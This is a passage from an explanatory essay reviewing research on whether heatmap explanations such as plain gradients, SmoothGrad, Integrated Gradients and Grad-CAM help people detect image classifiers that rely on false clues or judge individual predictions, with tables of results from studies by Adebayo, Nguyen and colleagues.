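The people who pasted in the bamboo knew to look for it, but a hospital usually won't know what false clue, if any, its classifier has learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

They trained classifiers on images in which one class always carried a false clue, either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a classifier relied on the clue, they added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes. They called the classifier faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the clue, and normal if fewer than 10% switched, whichever clue was added.

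The table shows the structural similarity between pairs of maps for the plain gradient when the clue was a tag.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal classifier on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Faulty and normal classifiers on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

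The gradient maps of the faulty classifiers highlighted the tag (first row), but the maps of normal classifiers highlighted it almost as much (second row), although those classifiers hardly used it. For dogs, the normal classifier's maps resembled the ideal map of the tag *more* than the faulty classifier's did. A bright tag on the map is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on the tag, as a bright watermark was in the experiment with cats and dogs.

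Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on the tag can test this directly by adding the tag to other images, as Adebayo and colleagues did. A heatmap would be most valuable for finding clues that nobody has thought to test.

The last row of the table covers an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and checks only untagged images. The two classifiers' maps were only weakly similar on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale, but the engineer has no normal version of the classifier to compare with. Two normal classifiers might also have quite different maps, as the separately trained X-ray networks did. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag.

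A classifier's use of the blurred background was even harder to detect. None of the methods showed it reliably, even when the researchers knew what to look for. A heatmap can mark a small object such as a tag, but blur is a property of a large area, so a viewer who saw the background highlighted wouldn't know that blur was the reason.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect clues that the user doesn't know about in advance. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" at this.

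### Can people spot a faulty classifier?

A computer calculates these similarity scores, but a person has to look at a map and decide what to do. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, points out that if people judge maps by eye, researchers would still have to show that the conclusions people draw help with their task, even if the maps scored perfectly.

The 2020 debugging study included an experiment of this kind that tested the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. Participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the classifier's labels and heatmaps, and rated whether the classifier was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

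One classifier was normal, and another had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal classifier | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Classifier that relied on backgrounds | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With plain gradient maps, people rated the faulty classifier about one and a half points lower than the normal one, but with Integrated Gradients they rated it slightly higher. Most participants who saw the faulty classifier's maps said the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. This is a good result for the plain gradient, although some participants still recommended the faulty classifier.

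The study had no group that saw only photographs and labels, so we can't tell how much the maps helped. Participants could see the pasted backgrounds in the photographs, which may have made them suspicious even without a map.

Participants also saw classifiers with other faults, such as one trained on random labels and one with a scrambled top layer. They firmly rejected these, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong and seldom because of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may be specific to dogs. People who can't judge the labels, as with an unfamiliar kind of scan, might pay more attention to the maps.

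The 2022 study added the missing comparison, but tested SmoothGrad instead of the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some other kinds of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told half of the groups that the classifier might rely on a false clue.

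Among people who had no warning, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad, a statistically significant difference. The normal classifier's median rating was 4 in both groups. The maps therefore made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty classifier. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues count this as a failure because the participants did not clearly reject the faulty classifier.

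A warning didn't make the maps more useful. The median ratings of the faulty classifier were again 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, but this time the difference was not significant. The only group that rejected the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2, had received a warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. TCAV works well only if the user already knows which concept to name.

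### Judging one prediction at a time

Most users have to decide whether to believe one prediction, rather than whether to approve a whole classifier. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, studied this decision with 320 people recruited online. Each participant saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and had to say whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw a heatmap or another kind of explanation.

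Nguyen and colleagues tried the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped all three from the main experiment because the maps were too noisy to be useful. They kept Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of an image that best preserves the network's confidence.

They added two useful comparisons. One was a heatmap from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the network. The other replaced the heatmap with the three training images of the predicted class that the network treated as most similar.

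The table gives the share of correct answers for a mix of ordinary photographs and photographs altered to fool the network. The first column covers everyday ImageNet objects, and the second covers 120 dog breeds.

| Shown with the photograph, label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
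| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images worked best, significantly better than Grad-CAM. On dogs, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images both made people significantly worse at the task. The similar images were also more useful than Grad-CAM in a separate ImageNet test with 11 AI experts.

The heatmaps did better on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Nguyen and colleagues weighted these results to match how often easy and hard photographs occur in practice. A rule that accepts every label above a fixed confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence but no heatmap were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps were right about 87% to 89% of the time.

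This is the clearest benefit of heatmaps in these studies, but it may have little to do with explaining the network. The group shown heatmaps of the most prominent object also did better, although those heatmaps contained no information about the network being judged. The heatmaps may have helped by drawing attention to the object. For unaltered photographs of dogs, the confidence rule was right 81.1% of the time, and people did worse than the rule with or without heatmaps.

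Studies with people have also given mixed results. Arun and colleagues cite a 2019 study of diabetic eye disease by Rory Sayres and others, in which showing clinicians an Integrated Gradients heatmap brought no improvement over showing them the prediction alone. The debugging paper describes a 2020 study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and others, in which maps from layer-wise relevance propagation helped people understand how an image classifier behaved but were of limited help in predicting what it would do with new images.

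Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the usual automatic scores predict which heatmaps help people. They measured how well each map matched a hand-drawn box around the object, using overlap and the position of the brightest point, much as Saporta and colleagues did for X-rays. These scores correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the network's labels. A heatmap that marks the object accurately may therefore be no better at helping someone notice that the network is wrong.
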